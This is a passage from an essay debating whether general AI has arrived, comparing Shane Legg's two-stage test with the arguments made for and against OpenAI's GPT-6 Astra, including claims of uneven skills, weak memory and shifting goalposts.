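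The second stage exists because a fixed set of tasks can easily miss a weakness. Suppose a system fails at one in every 200 kinds of task that most people can do. If the first stage used 100 kinds chosen at random, it would have a 61% chance of missing every failure. A team that tried 1,000 kinds would have less than a 1% chance, and a team that knew how the system worked could look where failures were most likely.

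This is a much higher bar than Legg set in 2011:

| | Proto-AGI | Minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Basic | What people typically manage |
| Breadth | Four abilities and a range of simple problems | Every cognitive task most people can do |
| Failure at an unlisted everyday task | Doesn't matter | Enough to fail |
| Search for weaknesses | Not required | Months, with full access |
| Control of a body | Required | Not clearly required |

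ELLSA, a model that talks while it moves a simulated arm, meets the 2011 description on the lenient readings. To be a minimal AGI, it would also have to be able to fill in a form, follow the plot of a film and plan a weekend away. Gato would fail at the first stage.

The last row of the table is an exception. A language model with no body might qualify as a minimal AGI without meeting Legg's earlier description, so the new standard isn't just a stricter version of the old one.

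Legg's test also needs a rule about failures that people share. Months of searching would reveal weaknesses in any person, such as susceptibility to optical illusions and arithmetic slips. The fairest rule would be to give ordinary people each task the system seems to fail, and count the failure only if most of them succeed. Even then, the system would have to do every task that most people can do, which probably no single person could manage. Nobody has published a trial of this kind on Astra or any other model.

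### The case that AGI has arrived

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there" (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). But Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's claim that "we're there" is hard to assess because he was mainly predicting how people would look back on Astra.

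Four academics had already made a more careful case in *Nature*, seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) assume that people have general intelligence and argue that it comes in degrees. They argue that current AI can do many of the intelligent things people do, across more than one kind of problem, and that it would have satisfied Turing. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now generally intelligent machines. On this view, requiring AI to be perfect, or to have a mind that works like a human one, holds it to a standard that nobody applies to people.

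Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language models in particular might be general because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it becomes capable of much more. Predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and he sees no fixed limit to the tasks people can give such a model. He accepts that people can reason without language, since someone who loses language through brain damage can still play chess, but he finds no clean separation between the two in these models.

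*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This is a real weakness in their argument, because it is much easier to defend the claim that machines have some degree of general intelligence than the claim that they match people across the board, which most definitions of AGI require. Another objection is that language models' behaviour can't settle the matter, because engineers built them to predict tokens and know how they work. That is less convincing, since knowing what a network was trained to do doesn't reveal everything it can do.

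### The case that it has not

The most common objection to calling a system AGI is that its skills are uneven. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". His challenge resembles the second stage of Legg's test, though he was predicting failures rather than reporting them. Chen and colleagues can reply that people's abilities are uneven too, which is a good answer for unusual skills, such as composing music, but not for tasks that nearly everyone can do. If Walsh is right, Astra might meet Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI while failing Legg's test.

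A second objection is that the models don't keep what they learn. Astra can work out the rules of a game and use them until the game is over, but its weights don't change. Someone who starts a new job gets better at it with time, and may draw on the experience years later. Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck for AI. Saved notes and longer contexts reduce the problem, though in their view such methods don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Whether this rules out AGI depends on whether AGI is defined by what a system can do or by how it does it. If an assistant with good notes can do a year's work as well as a person, the objection is much weaker.

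Some of the researchers who popularized the term "AGI" are also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The autumn's mathematical results make that harder to argue about AI in general, but not all of them are evidence about Astra. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

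Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would need to read far less. Language models are inefficient in this respect, since most people have read a tiny fraction of what a model has. But this inefficiency would not lower a system's score on any of the human comparisons above.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, found no proof that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work or that it could invent things in an open-ended way. He judged it to be "Proto-AGI",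 but he didn't use the term in Legg's sense, since he didn't ask whether Astra could control a body.

### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

When Legg predicted human-level AGI in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he added that sceptics would deny it had happened. This was a safe prediction, because some people will deny almost any claim. Their denial wouldn't show that they were wrong, since people would also deny a false claim that AGI had arrived.

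Chen and colleagues more sharply criticise hypotheses that "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements", in a passage reproduced in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026). This criticism is fair when a critic drops a test only because a machine has passed it, but not when the critic has a good reason to change the test or never accepted it.

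Musser writes that researchers used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after each advance, including chess, Go and chatbots. They had a good reason to do so for chess, the best-known example. Deep Blue won largely by searching through huge numbers of moves, so chess did not measure what people had thought it did. To dismiss Astra in the same way, a critic would need to show that it also relies on a narrow trick, which is much harder to argue about a system that can write, program and learn new games.

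Several current standards for general AI are older than the systems that fail them. Whether or not they are good standards, nobody devised them to exclude Astra. Mark Gubrud's definition, which requires AI to rival the human brain, dates from 1997. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, required systems to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created. Hendrycks and colleagues published their test eleven months before Astra. When Nvidia's chief executive claimed that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus responded by referring to ten tasks he had proposed earlier with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They had said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

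The charge is stronger against critics who won't name a test they would accept. A sceptic who cited AI's very low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 should have become less sceptical after Astra's results in September, as did François Chollet, the benchmark's designer.

Companies can also change their criteria for AGI. Economists could try to measure what OpenAI's charter describes, but a "spiritual concept" is too vague for anyone to show that Astra falls short of it.

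Legg, who rejected September's claims, could face the same accusation as the sceptics he had predicted, because months of searching for failures is a tougher test than anything in his 2009 post. But he proposed that test before Astra existed, and in 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level AGI", without saying how to test for it.
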